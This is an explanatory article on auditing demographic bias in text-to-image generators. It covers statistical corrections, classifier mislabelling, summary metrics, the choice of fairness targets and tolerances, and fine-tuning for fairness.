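Auditors often test each occupation separately at the 5% level, so a balanced occupation fails one time in 20. If a model is balanced for all 20 occupations in an audit, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 150 occupations, at least one false alarm is practically certain, and there are seven or eight on average.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 occupations an auditor flags only results that chance would produce at most 0.25% of the time. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm across all the tests at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real skews. It tests the most extreme result at the 0.25% level, the next at 5% divided by 19, the next at 5% divided by 18, and so on, stopping at the first result that fails.

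The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged occupations to 5%. With 20 occupations, it ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, finds the last one whose p-value is at most its rank times 0.25% (5% divided by 20), and flags that result and all those ranked before it. This suits a first screening of hundreds of occupations, but Bonferroni or Holm is a better choice before accusing a company over a few of them.

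Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but also misses more real skews. With 100 images per occupation, a gap from 50% must be about 10 points to be statistically significant without a correction, and about 15 points with Bonferroni's correction for 20 occupations. If a model draws women in 30% of images, a standard test on only 20 images has about a 42% chance of detecting the skew, which falls to about 4% after the correction. To keep a 5-point margin of error across all 150 occupations simultaneously, an auditor would need about 193,000 images, compared with 57,750 without the correction.

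Statistical corrections make little difference when skews are very large. Hammad and Sowah found 110 significant results in 119 tests, where balanced models would have produced about six by chance. The corrections matter for moderate skews, which are what remain once a developer has started to fix a model.

### What mislabelling does to a share

More images do nothing about wrong labels. Let $\alpha_w$ be the fraction of women that a classifier labels correctly and $\alpha_m$ the fraction of men. If the true share of women is $p$, the measured share is on average

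$$m = p\,\alpha_w + (1-p)(1-\alpha_m)$$

A classifier that mislabels women and men equally often makes a skewed model look fairer than it is. If 10 of 100 images show women and the classifier is right 96% of the time for each gender, it will on average label 9.6 of the women correctly and 3.6 of the 90 men as women. The measured share of women is then 13.2% instead of 10%. This error is about as large as the sampling margin for 385 images, which is about 3 points. With the same classifier, the measured share would be 4% for a model that draws no women and 50% for one that draws women half the time.

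Solving the equation for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{m-(1-\alpha_m)}{\alpha_w+\alpha_m-1}$$

In the example, (0.132 − 0.04) / 0.92 returns the true 10%.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) first showed how much this matters in practice by comparing classifiers with human labels. People hired for the study labeled about 9,000 faces from each of two portrait generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. By their labels, 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2, one of the portrait generators, were women. A classifier with 97% average accuracy put the share at 61.0%, and one with 86% accuracy put it at 53.2%, which would look nearly balanced. The correction raised these estimates to 63.8% and 63.6%.

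For Stable Diffusion, Teo and colleagues used CLIP, an image-and-text matching model, which labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men correctly in a test on celebrity portraits. The prompt "A photo with the face of an individual" produced 18.6% women according to human labels, 20.3% according to CLIP and 18.7% after correcting for CLIP's errors. CLIP's estimate was therefore off by 1.7 percentage points, which Teo and colleagues express as 9.14% of the true share. In an audit with 100 images per occupation, random sampling variation would be much larger than this error.

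They also argue that measurement error casts doubt on some published debiasing methods, whose reported gains of 0.32% to 2.35% are smaller than the 4.98% error of the best classifier they tested on StyleGAN2. That error is a reasonable basis for doubting the size of the gains, but a weaker one for doubting their direction. If the same classifier labels the images from before and after debiasing with the same accuracy, its errors shrink the measured change in a group's share of the images by a constant factor but can't reverse it.

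The human labels also showed that wording had a large effect. Stable Diffusion drew women in 54.8% of images for the face of "a person" and 22.6% for the face of "one person", a difference far too large to be due to labelling errors or chance.

### Seven labelling tools against human judgement

Classifiers usually recognise men more accurately than women, and when they do, the error depends on the concept. For *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 images with SDXL, SD 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Their prompts covered 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and 10 each of activities, objects and places. Two people labelled every image, and the researchers compared these labels with those from seven tools that earlier audits had used or could have used.

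The first two columns of figures in the table give each tool's accuracy. The other two give $m$, calculated with the formula, for an occupation with 10% women and one with 90%, assuming the tool's accuracy is the same for both occupations.

| Tool | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | 10% women reads as | 90% women reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7% | 94.3% | 9.7% | 84.9% |
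| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 11.3% | 81.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8% | 88.3% | 9.9% | 79.6% |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 10.0% | 79.6% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 9.2% | 73.4% |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 9.4% | 69.5% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5% | 37.4% | 6.9% | 34.0% |

Six of the seven tools would measure women's share of a male-dominated occupation to within about a percentage point, but would understate it by 5 to 20 points in an occupation where nearly everyone is a woman. An auditor who checked a tool on pilots would therefore overestimate its accuracy for nurses. DeepFace's results for nurses in Gupta and Brown's audit fit this pattern.

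A classifier also has to handle images without a clear face. Human labellers could not assign a gender to 12.48% of the images on average, because they showed no person, several people or no visible face. CLIP labels these images anyway. CLIP-Prob discards images when its confidence is low, but it also discarded 81% of the clear images, leaving three or four per prompt.

For each prompt, Lyu and colleagues divide the absolute difference between the number of men and women by their total, then average the results over all prompts. A model that draws only one gender for each prompt scores 1. A perfectly balanced model should score 0, but chance imbalances raise its score to about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt and to 0.5 with three. Discarding most of the images is therefore enough to make a model look more biased. Dreamlike scored 0.80 with CLIP-Prob, compared with 0.63 with human labels.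 CLIP-Prob also ranked it as more biased than SD 3 Medium, when it was actually the least biased of the three models.

A tool's average can also be accurate only because its errors on individual prompts cancel out. MiVOLO's score for SDXL was within 1% of the human score, but its error on a typical prompt was equivalent to about 8 percentage points. FairFace's average was slightly less accurate, but it was clearly better on individual prompts, so it is the better choice for auditing occupations.

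Lyu and colleagues built an eighth tool that removes images without one clear face and then applies CLIP. It came within 1.3% of the human score for all three models. But they designed it after studying the other tools' mistakes on the same images, so it may do less well on new ones. All their prompts contained the phrase "one real person", to avoid crowds and stick figures. This wording may have led the models to produce more men, given the effect of "one person" on Stable Diffusion in the earlier experiment.

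The correction formula could correct the figures in the table, but only with the classifier's accuracy rates for each occupation. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of a model's nurses as women. With the 96% rates from the earlier example, the corrected share is 61%. If the classifier actually recognises only 65% of the women in nurses' caps and masks, and 99% of the men, the true share is 92%. An auditor could get better rates by labelling a hundred or so images of nurses by hand, though it may be simpler to label all the nurse images that way.

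### Labels based on appearance

Human labels are judgements of appearance too. Lyu and colleagues' two labellers agreed closely, but when they could not decide on a gender, the study counted the image as low quality and excluded it from the comparison. If a model drew many androgynous people, they would be left out of the count. The automated tools offer only "male" and "female". Such audits can therefore measure only the balance between people who look like women and people who look like men.

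Labels are less reliable for race. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, trained classifiers on FairFace, a collection of photographs with balanced groups that shares its name with the labelling tool. On test photographs, the classifiers were right 98% of the time for gender, 95% for age (under 40 or not) and 77% for race (seven categories). If the errors were spread evenly, a model that drew only white people would appear to draw nearly 4% of its people from each of the six other groups, and would pass an audit that checked only whether every group appears.

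Jung and colleagues acknowledge that such categories oversimplify identity and that the classifiers may themselves be biased. The labels also depend on the viewer, since people from different countries may well perceive the same face differently. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) recommends recruiting labellers whose backgrounds reflect the populations a system affects.

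Images without a usable label add uncertainty that a statistical margin of error doesn't include. If 40 of 100 firefighters look like women, 40 look like men and 20 wear masks, the share of women could be anything from 40% to 60%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 50%, which leaves out the masked images.

### One number for many occupations

An auditor who has measured 150 shares usually has to condense them. The table compares two invented models on four occupations, with an even split as the target.

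| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| CEOs who are women | 20% | 45% |
| Pilots who are women | 20% | 5% |
| Teachers who are women | 80% | 50% |
| Nurses who are women | 80% | 60% |
| Signed average gap | 0 points | −10 points |
| Average absolute gap | 30 points | 15 points |
| Largest gap for any occupation | 30 points | 45 points |

Model A scores better on the signed average because its errors in opposite directions cancel, as Ideogram's did. Model B scores better on the average absolute gap, which counts every skew regardless of direction. Model A scores better on the worst occupation because Model B's gap for pilots is larger than any of Model A's gaps.

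The signed average gap is nearly useless on its own for measuring fairness within each concept, although it does reveal a model that favours one gender in every occupation. The average absolute gap is the gap a user can expect for a randomly chosen occupation. The worst gap matters most to someone who needs pictures of the occupation where it occurs, such as pilots, and to anyone who wants a guarantee for every occupation on the list.

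The largest gap is the most sensitive to chance. Even if a model were perfectly balanced for 20 occupations, an auditor who generated 100 images of each would typically measure an average absolute gap of about 4 points and a largest gap of about 11. To correct for this, the auditor can find the occupation with the largest gap in one batch of images and then measure it again with a fresh batch.

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) combines skewed content, hallucinated content and how often images miss the prompt into a single logarithmic score. Researchers can use it to compare over a hundred models and follow trends over time, but a developer couldn't tell from a bad score which prompts to fix.

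### Many groups at once

To check combinations of attributes, such as old women, as well as single ones, Jung and colleagues adapted a measure from image search that looks for the largest gap over a whole family of groups. For a concept $c$, let $G_c$ be the distribution of generated images and $R$ a reference distribution, such as a balanced dataset or census figures. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a family of functions that assign a number to each image. *Multi-group proportional representation*, or MPR, is

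$$\mathrm{MPR}(c)=\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{G_c}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{R}[h(x)]\,\right|$$

If $h$ is 1 for pictures of older Black women and 0 for all others, its average is that group's share of the pictures. If every function marks one group in this way, a score of 0.05 means that no group on the list is more than 5 percentage points from its share in the reference.

The experiments mostly use decision trees, which sort images by up to three attributes and give each resulting group a value of +1 or −1. With these trees, the score is the sum of the groups' absolute gaps, so no single group's gap can exceed half the score. The tree that produces the maximum also shows which attributes are responsible.

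For "terrorist", SDXL scored 0.47 with one attribute at a time and 0.79 with three, so about 40% of the full score appeared only when the trees combined attributes. For "poor", the score rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. Considering more attributes can never lower the score, so a small rise is not evidence of a problem with combinations. Age had the largest gap of any single attribute in SDXL's images of poor people, which an audit of gender alone would have missed.

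MPR also showed that some fixes worked less well when attributes other than gender were included. FairDiffusion, the method from Friedrich and colleagues, cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's score for gender across a group of occupations by about three-quarters, but cut the score for gender, age and race together by less than a third. For CEOs, another method reduced the gender gap but left the model worse than the original once race was included.

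Measuring combinations of attributes again requires many images. Two genders, two age bands and seven races make 28 combinations. If all were equally common, a batch of 100 images would lack at least one of them about half the time. Jung and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 images per concept, which gives each combination about 36. When they repeated the measurement for CEOs with different sample sizes, the error shrank with more images and grew with deeper trees. They cite a case in which 27 attributes yield over seven billion combinations, so a full check would need billions of images. They instead use simpler functions and accept that some combinations go unchecked.

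They also prove that the average MPR over a sample of prompts is close to the average over all prompts, including unseen ones. This guarantee covers only the average, not the MPR of each prompt. To be 95% sure that the error is below 0.1, their formula requires at least 2,400 prompts drawn at random from what users ask for, a condition that almost no list of occupations meets.

### Whether the number measures unfairness

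A share can be accurate to a tenth of a point without measuring unfairness. Truong and colleagues call this a problem of *validity*, or whether a measurement captures the intended concept. They adopt a four-step process from the social sciences: describe the context, define the concept precisely, build a procedure to score it, and apply the procedure to data. They think researchers on generative AI tend to skip defining the concept.

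To fill it in, they ask what harm or benefit is at stake, which factors are *morally arbitrary* and should make no difference (such as race), and which are *morally decisive* and can justify different treatment (such as need). With $F$ for the distribution of harm or benefit, $s$ and $s'$ for two groups that differ in arbitrary factors, and $d$ for the level of the decisive ones, fairness requires

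$$F(\cdot \mid s,d)=F(\cdot \mid s',d)$$

They then criticize three widely used measures of stereotyping in generated *text*. One counts words that set a group apart from a supposed norm, one compares the sentiment of sentences about different groups, and one adds up emotional ratings of single words. All three are meant to measure stereotyping, but their scales can't be compared, and none has a threshold at which a difference becomes unacceptable. All three also rest on the assumption that no difference is justified. This is questionable for the measure that compares occupations, since a story about a janitor's day might reasonably differ in mood from one about an office worker's.

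The scheme is somewhat hard to apply to images because its formula is about people who receive harms or benefits, and a generated nurse is not a person. An audit of generated nurses therefore has to specify who is affected, perhaps male nurses who never see themselves depicted or teenagers choosing a career, and that choice affects what it should measure. The number of women matters if the concern is what teenagers come to believe. But if the concern is demeaning portrayal, adding images like the sexualised female construction workers that Kay and colleagues found in search results would raise the share of women and make the problem worse.

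Truong and colleagues also advise setting priorities by how common a harm is, how severe it is and whom it affects. An auditor who can't generate 57,750 images could start with a small batch for each of 150 occupations to find the extreme skews. Most of the images could then go to the occupations where a moderate skew would do serious harm.

### Looking for skew outside the list

All of these methods start from a list of concepts and attributes written by a person. *OpenBias* (2024) uses a language model to write part of the list. Given a caption such as "a chef in a kitchen", the language model proposes attributes that the caption doesn't specify, the possible values of each, and a question to ask about the picture, such as whether the chef is a man or a woman. A filter removes proposals for attributes that the caption already specifies. The image generator then creates pictures from the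 caption, and a second model labels them by answering the questions.

If the answers fall into $K$ classes with shares $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the severity of the skew is

$$1+\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln K}$$

The *OpenBias* score is 0 for an even spread of answers and 1 if every answer is the same. It stays low for moderate skews. A split of 70 to 30 scores only 0.12, and even 90 to 10 scores 0.53. *OpenBias* can calculate the score for each caption or for an attribute across all captions, but only the score for each caption corresponds to a conditional share.

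This approach leaves the attributes open-ended, but its captions still come from an existing collection. Two other projects work on single prompts. *TIBET* (2024) proposes possible biases for any prompt a user enters and tests for them with altered versions of the prompt. In *GradBias* (2024), D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues also try to explain a skew, by estimating how much each word of the prompt contributes to it.

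*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for the prompts as well. It starts with 15 prompts from a language model and scores each for lack of variety. It then keeps the five worst, has the language model write two variants of each, adds five new random prompts and repeats. A variant of "a doctor" might be "a dentist", so the search can move from one occupation to another.

To score a prompt, the program generates 15 images and has the language model write 15 more specific versions of the prompt, such as "a female doctor". CLIP rates how well each image matches each version. If some versions have no good match among the images, or some images match none of the versions, the prompt counts as biased. No one has to name the attribute in advance, and the unmatched versions show what is missing from the images.

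The search mostly found repetitive settings, such as a dog that always played on grass, but it also found a prompt for which FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists. An auditor interested in how people are depicted has to instruct the language model to vary gender, race and age. In a user study, participants agreed in 36 of 40 comparisons that prompts from the search gave more biased images than random prompts.

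On a list of occupations, the score's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual demographic skew of each workforce, compared with 0.64 for *OpenBias*. The score lost this lead when two other matching models were used in place of CLIP, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62, and Cohen and colleagues chose CLIP after seeing these results. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports a much larger lead over *OpenBias*, with 91.6% accuracy in detecting biases against 31.1%. But its test included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which *OpenBias* was not designed to find.

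This kind of search also worsens the multiple-testing problem, because it keeps the most extreme-looking results. A balanced prompt produces at least 12 people of the same gender in 15 images about 3.5% of the time. A search of 25 rounds includes 375 prompts, and if all were balanced, about 13 would look that skewed by chance. The prompts it flags therefore need a second batch of images before anyone relies on the results.

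The search also doesn't reveal how common skewed prompts are, since it deliberately avoids typical ones. It can detect that something is missing only if the language model mentions it. Cohen and colleagues concede that the language model may itself be biased. If it never writes "an elderly female welder", the program won't detect her absence.

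## Choosing a target and a tolerance for each concept

To judge whether a model depicts doctors fairly, someone must decide what share of the images should show each group, even if the actual shares are measured perfectly. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) leaves that decision to the user.

Their program sits between the user and an image generator. The user picks a target, such as equal shares, US figures, worldwide figures or a custom distribution. A language model, GPT-4o, identifies the concept in the prompt and supplies demographic figures for it, with sources and a confidence score. For "doctor", the paper's example figures are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The program writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the images among these prompts in the target's proportions. With those figures, the program would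 request a Black doctor in 3 of 50 prompts. If GPT-4o finds no reliable figures, the program aims for equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

Nizam and Davis tested 30 occupations (ten each of high, moderate and low prestige) and six other descriptions, such as "a smiling person" and "a person suspected of a crime". For each occupation, they made 50 images with the original prompt and 50 for each target. They used software to estimate skin type from the colour of the face. Their main model was Realistic Vision 5.1, a photorealistic variant of Stable Diffusion. They also tested SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 2. All four models are now old.

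Without intervention, 69% of the people Realistic Vision generated in high-status jobs had skin type II, and fewer than 2% had type V or VI. In low-status jobs, over 48% had type V or VI. With equal shares as the target, types V and VI rose to 30% in high-status jobs, and type VI fell from 34% to 18% in low-status ones.

To compare models, the paper groups the skin types into light, medium and dark. With $p_i$ for the observed share of each group and $q_i$ for its target, here one third, the error is

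$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}(p_i-q_i)^2$$

The error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if all the images fall into one group. The table shows the error before and after the intervention.

| Model | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.179 → 0.023 | 0.122 → 0.027 | 0.087 → 0.039 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.313 → 0.012 | 0.110 → 0.020 | 0.019 → 0.007 |
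| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.056 → 0.014 | 0.041 → 0.020 | 0.020 → 0.003 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.037 → 0.017 | 0.027 → 0.003 | 0.024 → under 0.001 |

The error fell in all twelve cases, though its exact size is doubtful. For Realistic Vision's high-status jobs, the published shares imply an error of at least 0.22, not 0.179.

Other methods did worse on the same model. EntiGen, which adds a request for diversity to the prompt, raised the average error from 0.129 to 0.378, and 93% of the people in its images of low-status jobs had dark skin. FairDiffusion more than halved the error for high-status jobs but nearly doubled it for low-status ones, so a user who tested it only on doctors and lawyers would have missed the increased error for jobs such as janitor.

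For occupations, the program sets its target by race, but the test measures skin tone. Equal shares of White, Asian and Black people need not produce equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. In one stress test, the target was 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian. Of the 50 images, 43 showed skin type VI, the darkest, and none showed type IV or V. The model apparently gave nearly every Black person this skin type, so the program could meet a racial target and still leave out most of the variety within a group.

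For the other six descriptions, the program used equal shares of the skin types. Nizam and Davis decided against using arrest records as a target for "a person suspected of a crime" because the records partly reflect police practices. That decision is reasonable, but the designers made it rather than the user.

### Equal shares or workforce shares

Suppose that 22% of programmers are women. A model that shows women in 22% of its images of programmers meets the workforce target exactly but misses equal shares by 28 percentage points. A model that shows 50% does the opposite, and one that shows 36% misses both targets by 14 points. An amplification gap of zero therefore counts as success only if the workforce share is the target.

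The choice of target can also change which model ranks best. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, requested one image for each of 75 professions from 13 commercial generators. On average, men make up 81% of US workers in the 25 professions dominated by men and 17% in the 25 dominated by women. Amazon's Nova Canvas showed 64% men in the first group and 38% in the second, which was the closest of any model to equal shares but 17 and 20 points from the workforce. Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed 88% and 24%, only 7 points from the workforce in both groups but much further from an even split. These figures are rough because each group had only about 25 images per model.

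Equal shares are a practical target because they are the same in every country and need no statistics, so they work for concepts such as "a friendly person" that no labour office counts. They also keep the effects of past discrimination out of new pictures.

The main objection to equal shares is that they misdescribe the world. Someone who always sees as many female programmers as male ones may conclude that there is no imbalance left to fix. The objection is weaker for a brochure, because a few portraits make no claim about the labour market. It is stronger for a school textbook, since experiments by Kay and colleagues suggest that people adjust their estimates of an occupation's gender balance to the pictures they see. For race, equal shares also depend on how many groups are listed. Each group gets 25% if there are four and 14% if there are seven.

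Workforce shares are easier to defend as truthful, and users seem to prefer something close to them. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men or women in six categories, including CEOs, firefighters, nurses and thieves. Nine unrelated questions disguised the purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one category, ranging from zero to ten women, and chose the one with the most appropriate mix.

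About 26% chose exactly the share they had estimated, and many others came within 10 percentage points of it. Only 5% chose an even split. Another 12% wanted the gender that is less common in reality to be the majority, and 14% wanted only the more common gender, perhaps because they were thinking of a typical example. Women and men answered similarly.

This is good evidence against assuming that users want a 50/50 split, but the study's design may overstate how much they want images to match real statistics. Participants had just estimated the real proportions, and a picture of ten people shows a proportion while a single portrait does not. They also preferred the proportions they *believed* to be real. They estimated that 80% of CEOs were men, whereas the figure for the 500 largest US companies is about 90%, so a model that matched official data could still look wrong to them.

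The argument against using workforce shares as targets is that the workforce itself may be unfair. If discrimination kept women out of a job, a generator that reproduces the imbalance helps make it look natural. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) concede that this applies to their own benchmark, and say that matching the workforce shows only that a model adds no further bias. This standard is modest but useful for models that exaggerate real imbalances, and anyone can check it against published workforce statistics.

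Richter and colleagues do not think that preferences alone should determine the choice. They ask designers who depart from users' expectations to state their value judgements openly.

### Whose workforce?

A service with users in many countries also has to decide which country's or region's figures to use. According to Eurostat figures reported by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, women made up 19.5% of information and communication technology specialists in the European Union in 2024, but 13.0% in Czechia and 27.6% in Estonia. A generator that depicted 20% of these specialists as women would be half a percentage point too high for the EU, 7 points too high for Czechia and nearly 8 points too low for Estonia. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would pass for the EU and fail for both countries.

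The figures also change over time, so a model can fall out of compliance even if it stays the same. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Bulgaria's share fell from 29.1% to 27.0% in one year, while the EU's rose by 3 percentage points between 2015 and 2025.

Contreras compared the same images with US and global workforce figures. In professions dominated by men, the share of men in the images was 11.9 percentage points higher than in the US workforce but only 8.5 points higher than in the global one. Using the global figures therefore reduced the measured error by nearly a third, though it didn't change the direction. Both sets of figures are uncertain, because Contreras had four language models look them up and took the median of their answers.

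When a prompt doesn't name an occupation, the images can be compared with a population instead of a workforce. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared faces from eight Western and Chinese models with the world population. Three of the models drew white people in more than 80% of images, though white people make up only about 11% of the world population. The same output would look nearly accurate if compared with a country where 85% of people are white.

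An operator could use the figures for each user's own country, but the picture may be meant for another country, as when a Czech designer works for an Estonian client. A global average avoids guessing where the picture will appear, but it describes no particular country. Equal shares don't depend on any country's figures, which may be the best practical argument for them in an international service.

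### Letting the user decide

Hammad and Sowah end their audit by asking who should decide on the right ratio, but don't answer the question. Nizam and Davis say the person using the pictures should decide, within a system that records the choice. No single target suits every use. A recruiter may want to show more women than the profession now has, whereas someone writing a report on the profession may want the actual share. For some requests, such as historical scenes, the facts determine who should appear.

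But a user can also choose a target that excludes people. If a company requests only white executives and the generator produces only white executives, the alignment error is zero. Nizam and Davis acknowledge this risk and claim only that their method makes the choice visible. The company can already type "a white CEO" into any generator, so a declared target gives it little new power and leaves a record. An operator could also refuse targets that exclude a group.

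Many users will probably never choose a target, so theirs will be the default that the operator sets. Being able to change the default helps a design agency that orders thousands of pictures, but it does little for someone who types "a doctor" and takes the first result.

### From a target to a pass mark

Judging whether a model is close enough to a target also requires a tolerance. Smith and colleagues distinguish *target fairness*, which measures the distance from a chosen ideal distribution, from *threshold fairness*, which also sets the largest acceptable distance. A study that finds a model's images of programmers 8 points short of an even split has measured target fairness. If the study had also set a limit of 5 points, the model would have failed to meet it.

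Smith and colleagues found that most studies either measure how far a model's outputs are from a target or only describe a skew, without setting a threshold for passing. This is enough for exploring a problem or comparing models, but not for certifying a model or announcing that a fix has made it fair, because without a threshold any reduction in the gap can be called a success. They also found that researchers rarely justify their choice of target.

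They name two clear examples of threshold fairness. One is the repetition bound of Cheng and colleagues, which can be checked after every picture. The other is *INFELM*, in which TikTok researchers Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 246 prompts, with 100 images per prompt. The prompts covered occupations, wealth, crime, beauty and other sensitive subjects.

*INFELM* takes equal shares as the target. For a group with target share $p_g$, a model passes if

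$$\left|\frac{n_g}{N}-p_g\right|\le 0.2\,p_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of images that show the group and $N$ the total. The share of women must therefore lie between 40% and 60%, and each of five skin-tone groups must have between 16% and 24%. Jin and colleagues derive this from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. But their version is looser. A split of 60 to 40 passes, although 40 is only two-thirds of 60. The original rule would require at least 44% women.

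They also calculate an overall score for each model by adding up the groups' distances from the target and dividing by the largest possible total. A model passes if its score is below 0.2. For gender, this again allows each group 40% to 60% of the images. For skin tone, the score is more lenient than the rule for each group. If one group had 5% of the images and the other four had about 24% each, the model would score 0.19 and pass, even though the smallest group is far below the 16% minimum.

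None of the nine models passed. Gender scores ranged from 0.36 for DALL·E 3 (equivalent to a 68–32 split) to 0.87 for Realistic Vision 6.0 (94–6). Skin-tone scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.81. These are all old models. The published table gives only one score per model, so even a pass would not have shown that the model was fair for each concept.

A second test checked whether prompts that specify a group, such as "a female lawyer", produce images of that group at least 80% of the time. All nine models passed for gender and failed for skin tone.

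The rule does not account for chance. With 100 images, a model whose true share of women is 35% would have a measured share between 40% and 60%, and so pass, about one time in six. Smith and colleagues want thresholds to account for this uncertainty, and an auditor could do so by passing a model only if the whole margin of error lies within the tolerance. With 100 images, a model would then pass only if its measured share were exactly 50%, but with 385 images it would pass with any measured share from 45% to 55%.

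In 2023, Naik and Nushi compared 50 images per occupation with US workforce figures and counted how many of 43 occupations came within 5 percentage points. The count was eight for DALL·E 2 and seven for an early Stable Diffusion. Naik and Nushi did not say how many occupations must fall within this band, so their tolerance describes the results without setting a standard for the model as a whole. It is therefore understandable that Smith and colleagues list the audit under target fairness in one passage and threshold fairness in another.

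The result is now dated, and the test was slightly harsher than it looks. With 50 images per occupation, even a model that matched the workforce perfectly would come within 5 percentage points of the real share of women only about half the time for an evenly split occupation, and about three-quarters of the time for one with 10% women. Such a model would still have met the tolerance for far more than eight of the 43 occupations. Both models' shares of women correlated with the real ones, at 0.84 and 0.87, so they mostly reflected which jobs employ more women but got the proportions wrong.

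### One tolerance or many

How strict a 5-point tolerance is depends on the size of the target. If a group makes up 4% of an occupation, a model that never shows it is only 4 points off and passes. With a tolerance of one fifth of the target, as in *INFELM*, that model fails, but testing small groups takes many more images. The last column of the table gives the number of images needed for the margin of error to match that tolerance.

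| Target share | Within 5 points | Within a fifth of the target | Images needed for the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45–55% | 40–60% | about 100 |
| 22% | 17–27% | 17.6–26.4% | about 340 |
| 9% | 4–14% | 7.2–10.8% | about 970 |
| 4% | 0–9% | 3.2–4.8% | about 2,300 |

The quality of the target is another reason to vary the tolerance. With a 10-point tolerance, a model that drew 20% women for "cleaner" would pass if the target were the 29% for janitors, but fail if it were the 46% average that Gupta and Brown used. A 5-point tolerance around that average would be more precise than the average itself. An auditor could widen the tolerance, but specifying which job the prompt means would be better.

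Measurement error also differs between concepts, so a tolerance that works for pilots may be narrower than the classifier's error for nurses.

The most important evidence would concern harm. Researchers could repeat the experiments on viewers' beliefs for many occupations, with several gender mixes, to find out how far a share can be from the target before it changes what people believe or which careers they consider. A job that teenagers are thinking about might then deserve a tighter limit than one that few people picture. No one seems to have run such a set of experiments. Jin and colleagues chose their subjects because they considered them sensitive, but applied the same limit to all of them.

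Viewers' judgements could also help set the target and tolerance. Klassert and colleagues found that standard bias measures agreed only partly with users' ratings of the same models, so a tolerance fixed in percentage points may not match what people find unfair. In the survey by Richter and colleagues, answers varied by concept. For CEOs, 43% of participants chose a gender balance between their estimate of reality and an even split. For firefighters, only 14% did, and 37% wanted a larger majority of men than they believed to exist.

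The answers about CEOs suggest that a tolerance need not be centred on one target. For programmers, an operator could accept any share of women from 22%, the workforce share, to 50%, an equal share. Supporters of either target would consider a model that showed 5% unfair, and the range would exclude it. It would not settle their disagreement about which target is right.

Separate tolerances also let an operator cheat by loosening the tolerance wherever the model does badly. Smith and colleagues recommend registering the criterion before the test. For a list of 150 occupations, that means publishing a target and a tolerance for each, with a reason for any that differs from the default.

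## Debiasing trained on occupations: what carries over to other prompts

Once someone has chosen a target for each concept, developers can try to change the model so that its images meet those targets. Most published methods for doing this use a list of occupations. But people also ask for flamenco dancers, oil paintings of philosophers and assistants in pink hats, and nobody can list every such prompt. A debiasing method is therefore much more useful if it also works on prompts its developers never thought of.

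Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, retrained part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 other occupations, on web captions and on prompts by real users. The model is old now, but few experiments show so clearly how far debiasing carries over to other prompts.

### How the retraining works

Each round of training starts with one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a plumber, a person", and a batch of 24 pictures that the model generates from it. A classifier estimates the probability that each picture shows a woman. The *distributional alignment loss* then gives the pictures target genders in four steps:

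1. Draw 24 labels at random from the target distribution. If the target is equal shares, one draw might contain 13 women and 11 men.
2. Match the labels to the pictures so that the classifier's probabilities would have to change as little as possible. The "woman" labels go to the pictures that already look most female.
3. Average the result over all possible draws. Each picture now has a probability that it should show a woman.
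4. Give each picture its more probable label, but use the label only if its probability is at least 80%.

With $h(x_i)$ for the classifier's probabilities for picture $i$, $y_i$ for its target label, $c_i$ for the probability of that label and $C$ for the 80% threshold, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge C]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(h(x_i),y_i\big).$$

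The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is small if the classifier already assigns the picture its target gender with high probability, and large if it doesn't.

When the target is an equal split and there are 24 pictures, the ten most female-looking pictures get the target "woman", the ten most male-looking get "man", and the four in between don't count towards the loss. If all 24 pictures show men, training pushes ten of them towards looking like women. If between 10 and 14 show women, no picture has to change gender. With a fixed quota of 12 women, training would keep correcting batches that are uneven only by chance, which is roughly why Shen and colleagues use random draws.

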